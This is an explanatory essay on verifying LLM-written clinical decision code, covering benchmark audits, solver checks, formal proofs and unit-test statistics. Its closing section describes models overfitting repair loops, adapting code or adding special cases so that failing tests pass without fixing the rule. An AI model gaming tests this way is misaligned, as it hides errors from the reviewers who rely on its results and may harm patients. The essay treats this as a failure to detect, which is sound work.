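Krohn-Grimberghe reports "over 20" errors, and these categories add up to 20. The text describes one more, in the code for APACHE II, a severity score used in intensive care. The code used a different field name from the one in the data, so patients never got their points for chronic illness. The 21 errors affect 19 named calculators out of 55, about a third. The true number of errors may be slightly lower, because the change to MELD was a choice of version rather than a mistake like the change to the CURB-65 threshold.

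Only the two broken file paths would clearly have stopped a program. Nearly all the other errors could return a believable number, and researchers used some of those numbers as the official answers when grading language models.

Krohn-Grimberghe doesn't say who wrote the calculators. The misspellings suggest a person typed the code, since language models rarely misspell common words, but that is only a guess. The audit is therefore better evidence about published medical code in general than about generated code. The collection appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2024, and researchers had used it to rank models for over a year before the audit.

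In *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes*, Zhong, Luo and colleagues (2026) had language models write their own programs for the same 55 calculators, for comparison. They then ran the programs on 1,100 cases with the correct inputs supplied. The expected answers came from a corrected version of the benchmark.

| How the model wrote the programs | Crashes | Wrong answers |
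|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, without looking up the rules | 0 | 25.5% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, with lookup and repair | 4 | 11.0% |
| GPT-5.5, with lookup and repair | 0 | 5.1% |

"Repair" means the model could revise each program up to four times after seeing its results on eight example cases. GPT-5.5's programs never crashed, even when a quarter of their answers were wrong. Some of the wrong answers differ from the correct ones only in rounding or format, which might not matter to a patient. Results for older systems are hard to compare because the tasks differ. In *AgentMD* (2024), which had a model build risk calculators, 42 of 500 results (8.4%) disagreed with manual calculation.

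One of GPT-5.5's errors would be easy to miss when reading the code. The program had to convert 162.935 mg of hydrocortisone, a steroid, into the equivalent dose of dexamethasone, a stronger one. It searched the drug's name for "cortisone" before "hydrocortisone". Because "hydrocortisone" contains "cortisone", the program treated the drug as cortisone, which is weaker, and returned 4.89 mg.

The benchmark's answer is 6.029 mg, which also seems to be slightly wrong. By the usual conversion, 20 mg of hydrocortisone equals 0.75 mg of dexamethasone, a ratio of 0.0375, which gives 6.11 mg. Rounding the ratio to 0.037 produces the benchmark's figure. Krohn-Grimberghe had listed early rounding in this calculator as an error, and it appears to remain in the corrected version. The generated program's dose is about a fifth lower than either figure.

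We can't tell from these studies whether people or models write more reliable calculators, because the audit counted faults in programs while Zhong and colleagues counted wrong answers. But the mistakes look different. The published code had misspelled names and broken file paths, which a careful programmer could find without medical knowledge. GPT-5.5's programs ran smoothly, and their errors mostly concerned details such as formula branches, unit conventions, rounding and date limits.

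### Disease modules that scored near 100%

The hyperthyroidism program is a module in Synthea, free software from MITRE that generates fictional patient records for research and testing. Each module describes how a disease begins and how doctors test for and treat it. Modules only simulate patients, so a mistake produces unrealistic data and doesn't directly affect anyone's treatment. Writing a module is still similar to writing clinical decision code, because the author has to turn medical statements into conditions, steps and standard codes.

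Kramer and colleagues first used a one-line request to ask three models from 2024 for a module. GPT-4o's version gave the disease to the entire population at birth, and all three models supplied incorrect medical codes. The researchers then built a longer process in which a model drafted the module from a detailed list of facts and software checked its structure, for example whether every step led somewhere. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then scored from 0 to 1 how well the module represented each fact, and the drafting model received up to ten of the weakest points to correct. After repeated rounds, the modules from Claude and Gemini scored close to 100%.

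An expert on Synthea then examined both modules and judged neither fit for production. Claude's module made errors in pairing the start and end of medical visits, and it recorded the onset of the disease more than once. Gemini's module lacked some links between steps and referred to undefined values. Both consistently contained invented medical codes.

The scoring method explains much of the gap. The model had one chance to correct structural faults before the clinical review, and the later rounds aimed to raise only the clinical score. That score rewarded the presence of each fact but did not penalize unrealistic additions, such as visits that lasted for months. No step in the process looked up the medical codes. The study covers one disease and one expert's opinion, and newer models would probably make fewer mistakes. But a better model could still get a high score for a module with invented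 codes if the process never looks them up.

### Database queries for clinical trials

Lee, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Automating Clinical Trial Criteria Conversion*, studied code more similar to clinical decision code. Clinical trials publish eligibility criteria, the conditions a patient must meet to take part. The researchers asked eight models to turn the criteria of 19 trials into queries in SQL, the standard language for databases, using five prompts, for a total of 760 attempts.

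They report hallucinations in 249 attempts, or 32.7%, but their figures for the separate models add up to 235, or 30.9%. The rate ranged from 21.1% for Llama 3 8B, a small free model, to 49.5% for Claude 3 Sonnet. (Phi-3 had a rate of only 1.1%, but it produced a query in just 16.8% of its attempts.) The researchers sorted the 235 cases by type:

| Type | Cases |
|---|---|
| Real code of the wrong kind, such as a drug code where the query needs a diagnosis | 80 |
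| Placeholder for a person to fill in | 67 |
| Error in syntax or in the names of tables and columns | 63 |
| Code that does not exist | 20 |
| Ordinary words in place of a code | 5 |

Only 20 of these cases involved a nonexistent code, so "hallucination" here includes much more than invented codes. Leaving a placeholder is arguably good behaviour, since it shows a person where the model was unsure. Abioye and colleagues built placeholders into their pipeline, and one of the five prompts in this study encouraged them.

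The study's best-known result, that Llama beat GPT-4 by 75.8% to 45.3% on usable queries, is also doubtful. Lee and colleagues define this rate as the share of attempts that produced a query multiplied by the share without hallucinations. By that formula, their figures give 69.7% for Llama and 64.9% for GPT-4. The simplest prompt had the lowest average hallucination rate, at 13.8%, and a prompt with step-by-step guidance had the highest, at 40.8%. All the models are now old, so the types of error are more useful than the rates.

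In a separate test, the researchers ran some of GPT-4's queries on the records of a hospital in Seoul and compared the patients they found with those found by established lists of codes. The query for type 1 diabetes did well. The query for type 2 diabetes returned only patients who had the disease but missed about 97% of those who had it, probably because it left out the more specific codes under the general one. The pregnancy query found none of the right patients. Most people would notice an empty result, but they could miss the type 2 error unless they knew how many patients to expect, because everyone on the list does have the disease.

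### Which checks can find which errors

Besides the other error classes, the table also includes incomplete value sets, which are the likely fault in the diabetes query. Its entries are based on how each check works, not on measured detection rates.

| Error | Usual effect on the program | Checks likely to find it | Checks likely to miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted qualifier | Wrong answer | Review against the guideline by a clinician or second model | Static and solver checks, because the code is consistent without it |
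| Missing branch | Wrong answer, or no answer | Solver check, if no other rule covers those patients; review against the guideline | Annotated cases, if none needs that branch |
| Wrong threshold or boundary | Wrong answer near the limit | Test cases designed to sit exactly on the limit | Annotated cases, which rarely fall on it |
| Wrong coefficient or unit | Wrong answer, often for everyone | Annotated cases with independently calculated answers; silent running, if the error is large | Static checks, unless the language tracks units |
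| Wrong order in time | Wrong answer | Test cases with the dates reversed; review by clinicians | Annotated cases in which events happen in the usual order |
| Invented content | Wrong answer | Review that traces each condition to the guideline | Static checks |
| Invented medical code | Wrong answer, because the code matches nobody | Static check that looks up every code | Invented test patients, if their records copy the code from the program |
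| Incomplete value set | Wrong answer for some patients | Review of the list by clinicians; silent running, if somebody compares the number of matches with the number expected | Static lookup, because every code on the list exists |
| Misspelled field name | Crash or wrong answer | Static check against the list of real field names; annotated cases that depend on the field | Solver check, which may treat the misspelled name as a valid input |
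| Outdated version | Wrong answer | Static check against the current code list; review of the guideline's date and version | Annotated cases with answers from the same old version |

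## Checking the logic without running a case

A computer can check generated code before anyone has assembled test patients. The simplest checks compare the code with a fixed reference, such as the grammar of the language it is written in or the list of fields in the patient record. Others compare the rules with one another to find kinds of patients for whom two rules disagree or no rule applies.

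### Names, types, units and codes

The program that compiles CQL performs several of these checks. *CQL-to-ELM Translator Reference Implementation*, a page on the US government's eCQI Resource Center site, describes an open-source translator that turns CQL into ELM and validates both syntax and semantics. Syntax is the form of the code, so a missing bracket is a syntax error. Semantics here means whether the parts fit together. The line `AgeInYears() >= '65'` has correct syntax, but the quotation marks make 65 text, and the translator rejects the line because it can't compare a number with text. It also rejects a name that the author never defined. It accepts `AgeInYears() > 65` even when the rule should include patients who are 65, because the comparison is valid.

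Python checks only the syntax before it runs a program. If the age in the CURB-65 function arrives as text, the program stops with an error at the first patient, but other type errors produce no error message. For example, a hospital system might send the confusion value as the word "no". Python treats any non-empty text as True, so `if confusion: score += 1` gives a point to every patient recorded as not confused. The author can declare that `confusion` must be True or False and run a separate type checker, which reports any line that passes text instead. The program still has to check data that come from outside, because a type checker examines only the code.

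Some languages and tools also track units. If the urea limit is in mmol/L, a unit check rejects a result in mg/dL, because the first unit measures the number of molecules and the second measures their mass. This would catch a normal American result of 14 entered without conversion, provided the unit is included with the number. It wouldn't catch a mix-up between the limits for urea nitrogen (19.6) and whole urea (42), because both are in mg/dL.

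Checking field names and medical codes takes only simple lookups. Comparing the field names with the record's schema, which lists the fields a record can contain, exposes misspellings such as `liver_diease`. Looking up the medical codes in the official terminology exposes invented and retired ones. Neither lookup detects a real field or code that is wrong for the rule.

Another check is to trace each condition to a sentence in the guideline. *Refining and Aligning Clinical Reasoning with Health Guidelines via Formal Constraints* (Fan, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes VerClin, a system in which a language model breaks guidelines into small conditions. Each condition includes its comparison, value and unit, along with the passage that supports it. If the system's vocabulary can't express a condition faithfully, the system keeps it as a separate statement instead of forcing it into a broader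 category. A program can then check that the passage occurs in the guideline and contains the number in the code. This would catch the creatinine limit of 30 that Claude added to a kidney query, but it would miss `age > 65`, because the guideline's "65 or over" contains the same number.

These checks are fast enough to run after every draft, so a pipeline can send their findings back to the model along with the compiler's error messages. Code revised this way will contain few errors of form by the time a reviewer sees it, so most of the remaining errors will concern what the code means. In the study by Guindani and colleagues, every tree from GPT-5 mini had correct syntax on the first attempt, but many of the trees the researchers tested did worse than a physician at stabilising a simulated patient.

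### The kinds of evidence a rule may use

A rule can have correct types and units and still rely on the wrong kind of information. *Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Using Meta-Predicates and Domain-Specific Languages* (Bouzinier, Trifonov and colleagues, 2026) proposes a check for this. The paper's rules sort genetic variants, the places where a person's DNA differs from a reference, to find those that may cause disease. Every variable has labels for its purpose, its field of knowledge, its scale (such as a single variant or a whole gene) and the method that produced it. Whoever writes a rule declares which labels its evidence should have. Before the rule runs, a validator compares these declarations, which the paper calls meta-predicates, with the variables' labels.

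In one invented example, a rule selects variants that a database lists as causing disease, and it carries a declaration that it uses clinical evidence. An AI system replaces the database entry with a computer prediction of whether the variant damages a protein, because this raises accuracy on the training data. The validator rejects the change, since the prediction doesn't come from observing patients. This protection works only if the AI system can't also edit the declarations.

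According to Bouzinier and colleagues, CQL and Arden Syntax check data types but have no such labels. Their own language lacks CQL's support for reasoning about time, and its check still passes a rule with the wrong threshold. In their paper, for example, the description of one step excludes variants with a population frequency of 0.01 or more, while the code excludes only those above 0.01. Both versions satisfy the declarations. Each declaration needs only one matching variable, so a rule can also pass if it combines an unsuitable variable with a suitable one. The researchers chose this lenient test because many legitimate rules mix kinds of evidence. They present the system as a proof of concept and haven't measured how many errors it prevents.

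For CURB-65, useful labels would be the specimen and the substance. If the rule specifies blood and the variable `urea` is labeled "urine", the validator can stop the program before it scores anyone. If the limit is labeled too, the validator could also distinguish 42 mg/dL of urea from 19.6 mg/dL of urea nitrogen, which a unit check can't do.

### Gaps, conflicts and dead rules

Other errors appear only when the rules are side by side. Imagine that a model drafts the last step of CURB-65 as four separate rules:

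```
score <= 1                 ->  may be suitable for home treatment
score >= 1 and score <= 2  ->  consider hospital-supervised treatment
score > 3                  ->  treat in hospital as severe
score > 5                  ->  consider intensive care
```

A decision table lists every possible situation and shows which rules apply in each.

| Score | Home | Supervised | Severe | Intensive care | Finding |
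|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | | | | |
| 1 | yes | yes | | | Conflict |
| 2 | | yes | | | |
| 3 | | | | | Gap |
| 4 | | | yes | | |
| 5 | | | yes | | |

A patient who scores 1 gets two different recommendations, which is a conflict. A patient who scores 3 gets none, which is a gap. The rule for intensive care is dead, meaning it can never apply, because no score exceeds 5.

The way a program runs can hide these faults. The Python version of CURB-65 stops at the first rule that applies, so if two rules gave different recommendations for a score of 1, the program would always return the first. The function's last line suggests home treatment and has no condition. If a draft had `score > 3` where the function has `score >= 3`, a patient with 3 points would reach that line and get that suggestion. A search for gaps would miss this error because the last line covers every remaining patient.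 To find it, the checker has to give home treatment its own condition, a score of 0 or 1, and then look for patients whom no condition covers.

Somebody also has to specify which actions are incompatible. For example, a patient can receive hospital treatment and intensive care together, but can't be treated in hospital while staying at home. Some guidelines deliberately allow a choice. In the system Lu and colleagues built, the rules can return a set of permitted treatments, and a language model then selects from them.

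Programmers have automated such tables for over forty years. *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System* (Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, 1982) describes a checker for ONCOCIN, a program that advised Stanford doctors on treating cancer patients under experimental protocols. The checker gathered all the rules that set the same dose and listed every combination of their conditions. In one example, the dose of cyclophosphamide, a chemotherapy drug, depended on whether low blood counts called for a reduction, whether this was the first cycle of treatment, and whether it was the first cycle since significant radiation.

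Two of the eight combinations had no rule, both for patients with low blood counts who were not in their first cycle after radiation. For another combination, two rules gave different doses, and only one of them reduced the dose for low counts. The checker also found two rules that gave the same dose in the same situation. This did no harm in ONCOCIN, which stopped at the first rule that worked, but Suwa and colleagues note that a program that adds up evidence would count the same evidence twice. A CURB-65 program adds up points, so if a draft splits the blood pressure line into two separate tests, a patient with a pressure of 85/50 gets two points instead of one.

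While the team was building ONCOCIN, the checker suggested rules that the cancer specialist had overlooked, although the paper gives no number. It once proposed a rule for a combination of values that made no medical sense, and the team then realised that several yes-or-no variables were really values of a single variable. A later program, CHECK, described in *Checking a Knowledge-Based System for Consistency and Completeness*, also looked for unnecessary conditions and circular chains of rules.

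In *Improving Clinical Guidelines with Logic and Decision-table Techniques*, Shiffman and Greenes (1994) applied the method to a guideline itself, the CDC's advice on using immunization to prevent mothers from passing hepatitis B to their babies. They listed every combination of the relevant facts, removed the impossible ones, and found that some of the rest had no recommendation. A gap in generated code may therefore come from the guideline rather than from a mistake by the model. If the model fills such a gap with a plausible answer, the code looks more complete but is less faithful to the guideline.

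### From tables to solver queries

Tables soon become too large, because twenty yes-or-no conditions give over a million rows and a measurement such as urea can take any number of values. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver can check the logic without listing every combination. Given a formula about numbers and yes-or-no values, it searches for values that make the formula true or a proof that none exist. It may return no answer for some kinds of formula, but it easily handles simple comparisons and sums like those in CURB-65.

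Let C stand for background facts that hold for every patient, and let p1, p2 and so on be the conditions of the rules. The three faults then become three queries:

```
gap:        C and not p1 and not p2 and ... and not pn   has a solution
conflict:   C and pi and pj                              has a solution,
            where rules i and j have incompatible actions
dead rule:  C and pi                                     has no solution
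```

For the four draft rules, C limits the score to whole numbers from 0 to 5. The solver returns a score of 3 for the gap query and 1 for the conflict between home and supervised treatment, and it proves that no allowed score meets the condition for intensive care. A query for a patient whose tests add up to more than 5 exposes the draft that splits the blood pressure test in two, because the solver returns a patient who scores 6. Similar queries can also check for conflicts between guidelines when a patient has several diseases, as in *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* (2026).

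The solver's answers depend on C. If C omits the fact that scores are whole numbers, the solver may report a gap at 2.5, which wastes a reviewer's time. A false statement in C does more damage because it can hide an error. If C says that every patient has a urea result, the solver will never return a patient without one, although hospitals regularly admit such patients.

One remedy is to represent missing information explicitly. In VerClin, a condition can be supported, contradicted, both, or unknown, so an absent result doesn't count as a normal one. For CURB-65, a solver can then determine when a missing urea result matters by looking for two urea values that lead to different advice. Such values exist only if the other four features add up to 1 or 2 points. A hospital could have the program request the blood test in those cases and answer without it in the rest.

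### Comparing two versions of a rule

A solver can also search for a patient who gets different answers from two versions of a rule. If no such patient exists, the versions are equivalent. Here is the comparison for the two American urea limits, "above 19" and "above 20", using Z3, a free solver that works from Python:

```python
from z3 import Bools, Ints, If, Solver

confused, fast_breathing, low_bp = Bools("confused fast_breathing low_bp")
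age, bun = Ints("age bun")         # bun = urea nitrogen, whole mg/dL

def advice(limit):
    score = (If(confused, 1, 0) + If(fast_breathing, 1, 0) + If(low_bp, 1, 0)
             + If(age >= 65, 1, 0) + If(bun > limit, 1, 0))
    return If(score >= 3, 2, If(score == 2, 1, 0))   # severe, supervised, home

s = Solver()
s.add(age >= 18, age <= 110, bun >= 0, bun <= 300)   # background facts
s.add(advice(19) != advice(20))
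print(s.check(), s.model())
```

The program prints `sat`, which means that a solution exists, and then a patient, who could be the 70-year-old with a urea nitrogen of 20 and no other features. The age and other features can vary, but every solution has a urea nitrogen of exactly 20. Comparing "above 19" with "above 19.6" gives `unsat`, which proves that the two limits lead to the same advice for every patient who fits the background facts, as long as the laboratory reports whole numbers.

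The search works just as well for errors that affect very few patients. For example, a test on real cases could easily miss code that leaves out the systolic blood pressure condition. If the formulas include both pressures, a solver will return a patient with a reading such as 85/65, however rare such readings are.

The method needs a second version to compare with the first. This could be last year's program, a copy of the rule in another language, or an independent draft from the same guideline. The solver finds only differences between the two versions, so it misses any mistake they share.

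### An audit of dialysis requirements

Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, combined several of these queries in a system called VERIMED. They applied it to requirements for medical devices, not to clinical guidelines. But many such requirements, like clinical recommendations, make an action depend on a condition. One of the paper's examples requires an alarm if an infusion is active and its volume exceeds 400 mL.

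Claude Sonnet 4.6 translated 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine into formulas, using a fixed list of 85 variables so that all the formulas referred to the same things. The solver Z3 then showed that all the requirements could hold at once and that the condition in each of the 39 conditional requirements, considered alone, could be met. It flagged two requirements as redundant because the others already guaranteed them.

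One of these two requirements is that the machine stop the blood pump and sound an alarm if the venous pressure, measured in the line that returns blood to the patient, falls below a lower limit. Another requirement is that this pressure always stay at least 22.5 mmHg above the limit. If this is taken as a fact, the alarm can never be needed. But the alarm exists for when the pressure does fall, so deleting it as redundant would remove a safeguard. Hall and Eiers therefore treat redundancy as a reason for an engineer to look at the requirements. Similarly, if a guideline's recommendation that every pneumonia patient have a urea test were entered as a background fact, a rule for patients without a result would look as if it could never apply.

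To find ambiguous wording, the system had the model formalize each requirement five times, with settings that encourage variation, and used the solver to compare the results. Twelve of the 64 requirements (18.8%) produced formulas that were not equivalent. For example, the requirements set one limit on air in the blood line for flows of 0 to 200 mL/min and another for 200 to 400, so it is unclear which limit applies at exactly 200. The solver returned 200 as the value where the formulas disagreed. The paper lists 14 distinct readings for one requirement and six for each of two others. Five attempts can't produce that many unless some attempts counted more than once, so these counts are doubtful.

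The model then rewrote the 12 requirements until all five formalizations of each agreed. Agreement shows only that the model now formalizes the text consistently. One requirement originally had the machine give an anti-clotting drug at "the set rate or set volume", but the rewritten version mentions only the rate, and an engineer might have wanted to keep both options. VERIMED shows the new wording to the user, who has to notice such changes. A requirement whose five formalizations matched from the start may also be ambiguous, if the model produces the same interpretation every time.

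Hall and Eiers next planted faults in the requirements, such as changed limits and missing alarm triggers, based on types of problem reported to the US Food and Drug Administration. VERIMED compared each altered requirement with the formula for the original and detected a difference in 249 of 256 cases (97.3%). This shows that the formulas are precise enough to register small changes, but VERIMED may not find 97% of the errors in a new translation, because there is no correct formula yet to compare it with.

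In a further experiment, the researchers altered each of the 64 requirements once, had the model translate the altered text, and put the result back among the other 63. VERIMED detected 63 of these faults, all by comparing the altered version with the original. None of the faults made the requirements inconsistent, even though one reversed what the machine should do when the dialysis fluid is too cold. A set of if-then statements is easy to satisfy because all of them are true in any situation where none of their conditions holds. Even a conflict query, which makes two conditions hold at once, can't find an error unless it contradicts something else in the code.

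VERIMED also includes a round-trip test of the translation. The model translates the formulas into English and back into formulas, and the solver compares the new formulas with the originals. All 64 dialysis requirements passed. Of 144 requirements for a pump that lets patients control their own pain relief, 135 passed on the first try and the other nine passed after one round of repair. The mismatches included lost "else" branches and changed values.

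A round trip can succeed even if the first translation is wrong. With CURB-65, it might go like this:

```
guideline:        age 65 or over
first formula:    age > 65
back in English:  the patient is older than 65
second formula:   age > 65
```

The two formulas match, so the test passes. The solver never compares either formula with the guideline, so it can't catch a misreading that happened before the first formula was written. Hall and Eiers also measured how similar the English versions were to the original text, but a similarity score is unlikely to help here, since "65 or over" and "older than 65" are nearly the same phrase. A person who reads the English version and the original side by side is more likely to notice the difference.

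The solver's examples are also useful for repairs. Hall and Eiers asked the model 65 questions about what the machine must do in a given situation, and used the formulas to check its answers. With no feedback after a rejected answer, the model eventually got 55.4% right. Telling it which requirement it had violated raised this to 80.0%, and adding a specific situation that contradicted its answer raised it to 98.5%. This last form of feedback also listed the conflicting parts of the answer, which nearly reveals the solution. The formulas also served as the answer key, so an answer that matched a mistake in them would have counted as correct. Still, a pipeline for clinical code could use the same technique and send the model the example of the 70-year-old with a urea nitrogen of 20 instead of a general error message.

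VERIMED handles time poorly. Its formulas describe the machine at one moment, so a requirement that the pump stops and stays stopped becomes a statement that the pump is not running. Clinical rules often depend on time. A solver can handle two dated test results by treating the dates as numbers, but a rule about a whole course of treatment needs a logic that can describe sequences of any length.

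### What a proof covers

Researchers have used such logics on clinical protocols since the early 2000s. Protocure's *Project objectives*, a page from a European research project, describes work on two full-scale protocols from daily practice, one of them on jaundice in newborn babies. The team first wrote the protocols in Asbru, a language for treatment plans, and then in the language of KIV, a program that helps people construct and check mathematical proofs. A team can then try to prove a property of every possible course of treatment, for example that no patient with diabetes receives insulin before trying diet and tablets. In *Improving medical protocols by formal methods*, ten Teije, Marcos and colleagues (2006) concluded that the method was feasible, but it required experts to translate each protocol twice before proving anything.

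A successful proof shows that the code meets a formal specification, a precise statement of what it should do, for every input the specification covers. No number of test cases can establish this for a rule that uses continuous measurements. But if the specification wrongly uses `age > 65`, code proven to meet it will contain the same error, so somebody still has to compare the specification with the guideline.

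The formulas in a proof can also differ from the program that runs. A solver that uses exact numbers will prove that urea nitrogen divided by 2.8 is more than 7 if and only if urea nitrogen is more than 19.6. The proof is valid for the formulas, but Python's rounding error makes the program wrongly give a point to a patient at exactly 19.6. Solvers can account for rounding if the person who sets up the query includes it.

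Proofs are becoming much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports a collaboration with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Such work used to take experts years. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) explains that language models suit the task because a small, trusted program checks every proof. If the model writes nonsense, the checker rejects it and the model tries again.

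The proofs for the 123 libraries have limits that would also apply in a hospital. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they cover 239 ways of calling the libraries, with inputs under 64 MB and a simplified model of the computer. They show that the programs exit normally, without crashes or memory errors. Every library needs that property, so one kind of specification could serve them all. Clinical code needs a new specification for each guideline, because a version of CURB-65 that wrongly tests for `age > 65` instead of `age >= 65` would still pass a no-crash proof.

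## Testing against annotated cases and what a pass shows

A hospital without a formal specification can still check code on patients whose correct answer it already knows. A short program called a unit test feeds in the values from each annotated case, compares the output with the expected answer, and reports any difference. Programmers call the source of the expected answers the test oracle. For clinical code, it could be a doctor, an established calculator or an older database query. Here is a unit test with four cases for the CURB-65 function:

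```python
cases = [   # confusion, urea, resp_rate, sys_bp, dia_bp, age; expected score
    ((False, 5.0, 18, 130, 80, 40), 0),
    ((False, 5.0, 18, 130, 80, 70), 1),
    ((True,  9.0, 32,  85, 50, 80), 5),
    ((False, 8.0, 32, 125, 75, 50), 2),
]
for values, expected in cases:
    score, advice = curb65(*values)
    if score != expected:
        print(values, "expected", expected, "got", score)
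```

The function passes all four cases. If a draft left out the line for confusion, the third patient would score 4, and the test would print that patient's values with "expected 5 got 4". A pipeline can send this message to the language model that wrote the draft, ask for a correction and run the test again. This loop needs no reviewer once somebody has prepared the cases. But a draft with `age > 65` and no check of the systolic pressure would also pass, because none of the four patients is exactly 65 and the one with a low systolic pressure also has a low diastolic pressure.

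### Functions written from intensive-care records

Ossowski and colleagues ran such a loop for the 63 clinical concepts in CodeClinic, using intensive-care records from a hospital in Boston. Some concepts are single measurements or drug doses. Others combine several kinds of data. Sepsis, for example, depends on organ failure scores, signs of infection and the timing of antibiotics. For each concept, the researchers paired up to 1,000 intensive-care stays with a question each, such as how many hours passed before the patient started dialysis. They used about 100 of these stays in the repair loop and held back the rest.

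The model that writes a function can search the guideline text, explore the database and reuse functions from other concepts. It then revises each draft from a record of the second model's wrong answers, up to 100 times by default, until more than 90% of the answers are right. (The paper's text requires more than 90%, but its printed algorithm also accepts exactly 90%, so even this rule has a boundary error.)

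The system keeps the best draft so far, so a bad revision can't replace a better one. But when the attempts run out, it returns that draft even if it never reached 90%. Ossowski and colleagues call the finished functions verified, but they don't report, in the paper or its appendix, how many of the 63 met the threshold.

They do report how well a small model answered the held-back questions with and without the functions. For comparison, they trained the model further on the questions instead of giving it the functions.

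| Method | Single measurements (34 concepts) | One step of combination (17) | Several steps (12) | Overall, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 44.9% | 32.8% | 26.3% | 38.1% |
| Model with extra training | 57.1% | 36.5% | 27.9% | 40.5% |
| Model with the functions | 51.2% | 41.5% | 34.1% | 45.3% |

The overall figures for the model alone and the model with the functions are averages over the 63 concepts, but the figure for extra training is the plain average of the three columns. If it were also averaged over concepts, it would be 46.0%, slightly higher than the figure for the model with the functions, although the functions still did better on concepts that combine several measurements. The size of the gain from the functions is also uncertain, because Ossowski and colleagues call the small model Qwen3-4B in one sentence and Qwen3.5-4B in the next, and elsewhere they give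 Qwen3.5-4B a score of only 21.0% without the functions.

The functions led to only 45% correct answers, although the pass mark was 90%. Some may never have met the mark, and others may have fitted the 100 cases too closely. The model that calls the functions also makes mistakes. It has to choose a function, interpret the output, which can be in any format, and finish the calculation. For example, one question asks by how much a patient's highest troponin, a sign of heart damage, exceeds 0.1 ng/mL. If the function correctly returns a highest value of 0.35, the model still has to subtract 0.1, and its answer will be wrong if it gives 0.35 instead of 0.25.

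The calling model can also hide a fault in the function. In the researchers' published prompts, the model can query the database itself, so it may find the right answer even if the function is faulty. The scores, both in the loop and on the held-back questions, therefore measure the function and the calling model together. To measure the function alone, a fixed program would have to call it and compare the output directly, as in the CURB-65 test.

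Errors can also spread from one function to another. If a sepsis function relies on three others that are each right for 90% of patients, and their errors are unrelated, all three are right for only about 73% of patients. Ossowski and colleagues warn that about 100 examples per concept may be too few to expose rare cases, and that errors could pass unnoticed into systems that advise clinicians. They recommend that each hospital validate the functions locally before using them.

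### Calculators tested on eight cases

Zhong and colleagues tested their 55 calculator programs separately from the model that supplies the inputs. They drew eight example cases for each calculator at random and used the same eight in every round of repair. If an answer was wrong, GPT-5.5 received the expected and actual outputs.

The final test used 1,100 new cases, 20 for each calculator. Given the correct inputs, the finished programs got 56 wrong, about a fifth as many as GPT-5.5's programs got wrong without lookup and repair. Because both steps were removed together, this comparison doesn't show how much the eight test cases contributed.

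A hospital also has to obtain the program's inputs. When a smaller model extracted them from patients' notes, accuracy fell from 94.9% to 86.7%, which left 146 wrong answers. One man was taking atorvastatin, a drug for high cholesterol, according to his note, but the model recorded that he didn't have high cholesterol. His heart risk score should have been 5, but the program returned 4. That was the correct result for the inputs it received, so a unit test of the program couldn't find the error.

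Zhong and colleagues attribute 80 of the 146 errors to extraction and 66 to the programs. The 66 is puzzling because the same programs made only 56 errors when given the correct inputs. At least ten of the 66 probably involve values that counted as correctly extracted but reached the program in a slightly different form.

The program errors clustered in a few calculators, notably the one for steroid doses, where GPT-5.5's program mistook hydrocortisone for cortisone. If one steroid case in ten starts from hydrocortisone, eight random cases will include none 43% of the time, so the loop could easily have missed the mistake. The researchers acknowledge that eight random cases aren't guaranteed to cover every branch or boundary, and specially designed test cases are meant to do that.

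### How much a number of passes can prove

Suppose a program is wrong for a fraction *f* of patients. The chance that it is right for *n* patients chosen independently at random is (1 − *f*) to the power *n*. The usual upper limit on *f*, with 95% confidence, is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

```
(1 - f)^n = 0.05,   so   f = 1 - 0.05^(1/n)
```

| Cases tested, with no failures | Upper limit on the failure rate |
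|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

A calculator that passes all eight of its cases could therefore still be wrong for nearly a third of patients. Its error rate is probably much lower, since GPT-5.5's programs were wrong in about 5% of new cases on average, but the eight passes alone don't show that. Even a calculator that also passes all 20 of its new cases could have a failure rate as high as 14%.

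If some cases fail, the function's true accuracy can be estimated as a range. A function that gets 91 out of 100 cases right would just pass in CodeClinic, but its true accuracy could plausibly be from about 84% to 95%. At 84%, it would give a wrong answer for about one patient in six.

Some errors affect so few patients that an ordinary test set will usually miss them. The CURB-65 code without the systolic condition, for example, would have given the wrong score to one patient in 821. At that rate, a test on 100 random patients would miss the error 89% of the time. A tester would need about 2,460 random patients for a 95% chance of finding it.

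The calculation also assumes that the cases are a random sample of the patients the hospital will use the code on. Ten readings from one patient don't count as ten independent cases. The four patients in the CURB-65 test are invented, so their results can reveal a fault but can't support an estimate of how often the code fails. The same is true of the 25 invented records on which Abioye and colleagues ran their cancer pathways.

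### Repairing and accepting on the same cases

Both calculations apply only if the cases played no part in choosing or revising the code. A repair loop uses the cases for both, which makes the results look too good.

Choosing the highest-scoring of several drafts favours those that scored well by chance. A draft that is right for 85% of patients has about a 5.5% chance of getting at least 91 of 100 random cases right. If a model writes ten such drafts with unrelated errors, the chance that at least one reaches 91 is about 43%. The loop would accept that draft, although it is no better than the other nine.

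A model that is shown which cases failed can also revise its code to fit those cases without correcting the underlying rule. Suppose the code has the wrong urea limit for CURB-65, and the annotated patients nearest to the correct limit have results of 6.2 and 8.4 mmol/L. The model could change the limit to 8, and the code would pass every case but still wrongly deny a point to patients with a urea of 7.5. It could even add a separate line of code for each failed case.

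Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues measured this effect in general software in *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025). They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet fix reported bugs in open-source Python programs and checked the fixes with tests that the model had written. If a fix failed, the model could revise it up to 15 times. Revision produced 22 more fixes that passed, but 14 of them (64%) failed hidden tests written by the programs' developers. Of the 229 fixes that passed without revision, 50 (22%) failed the hidden tests.

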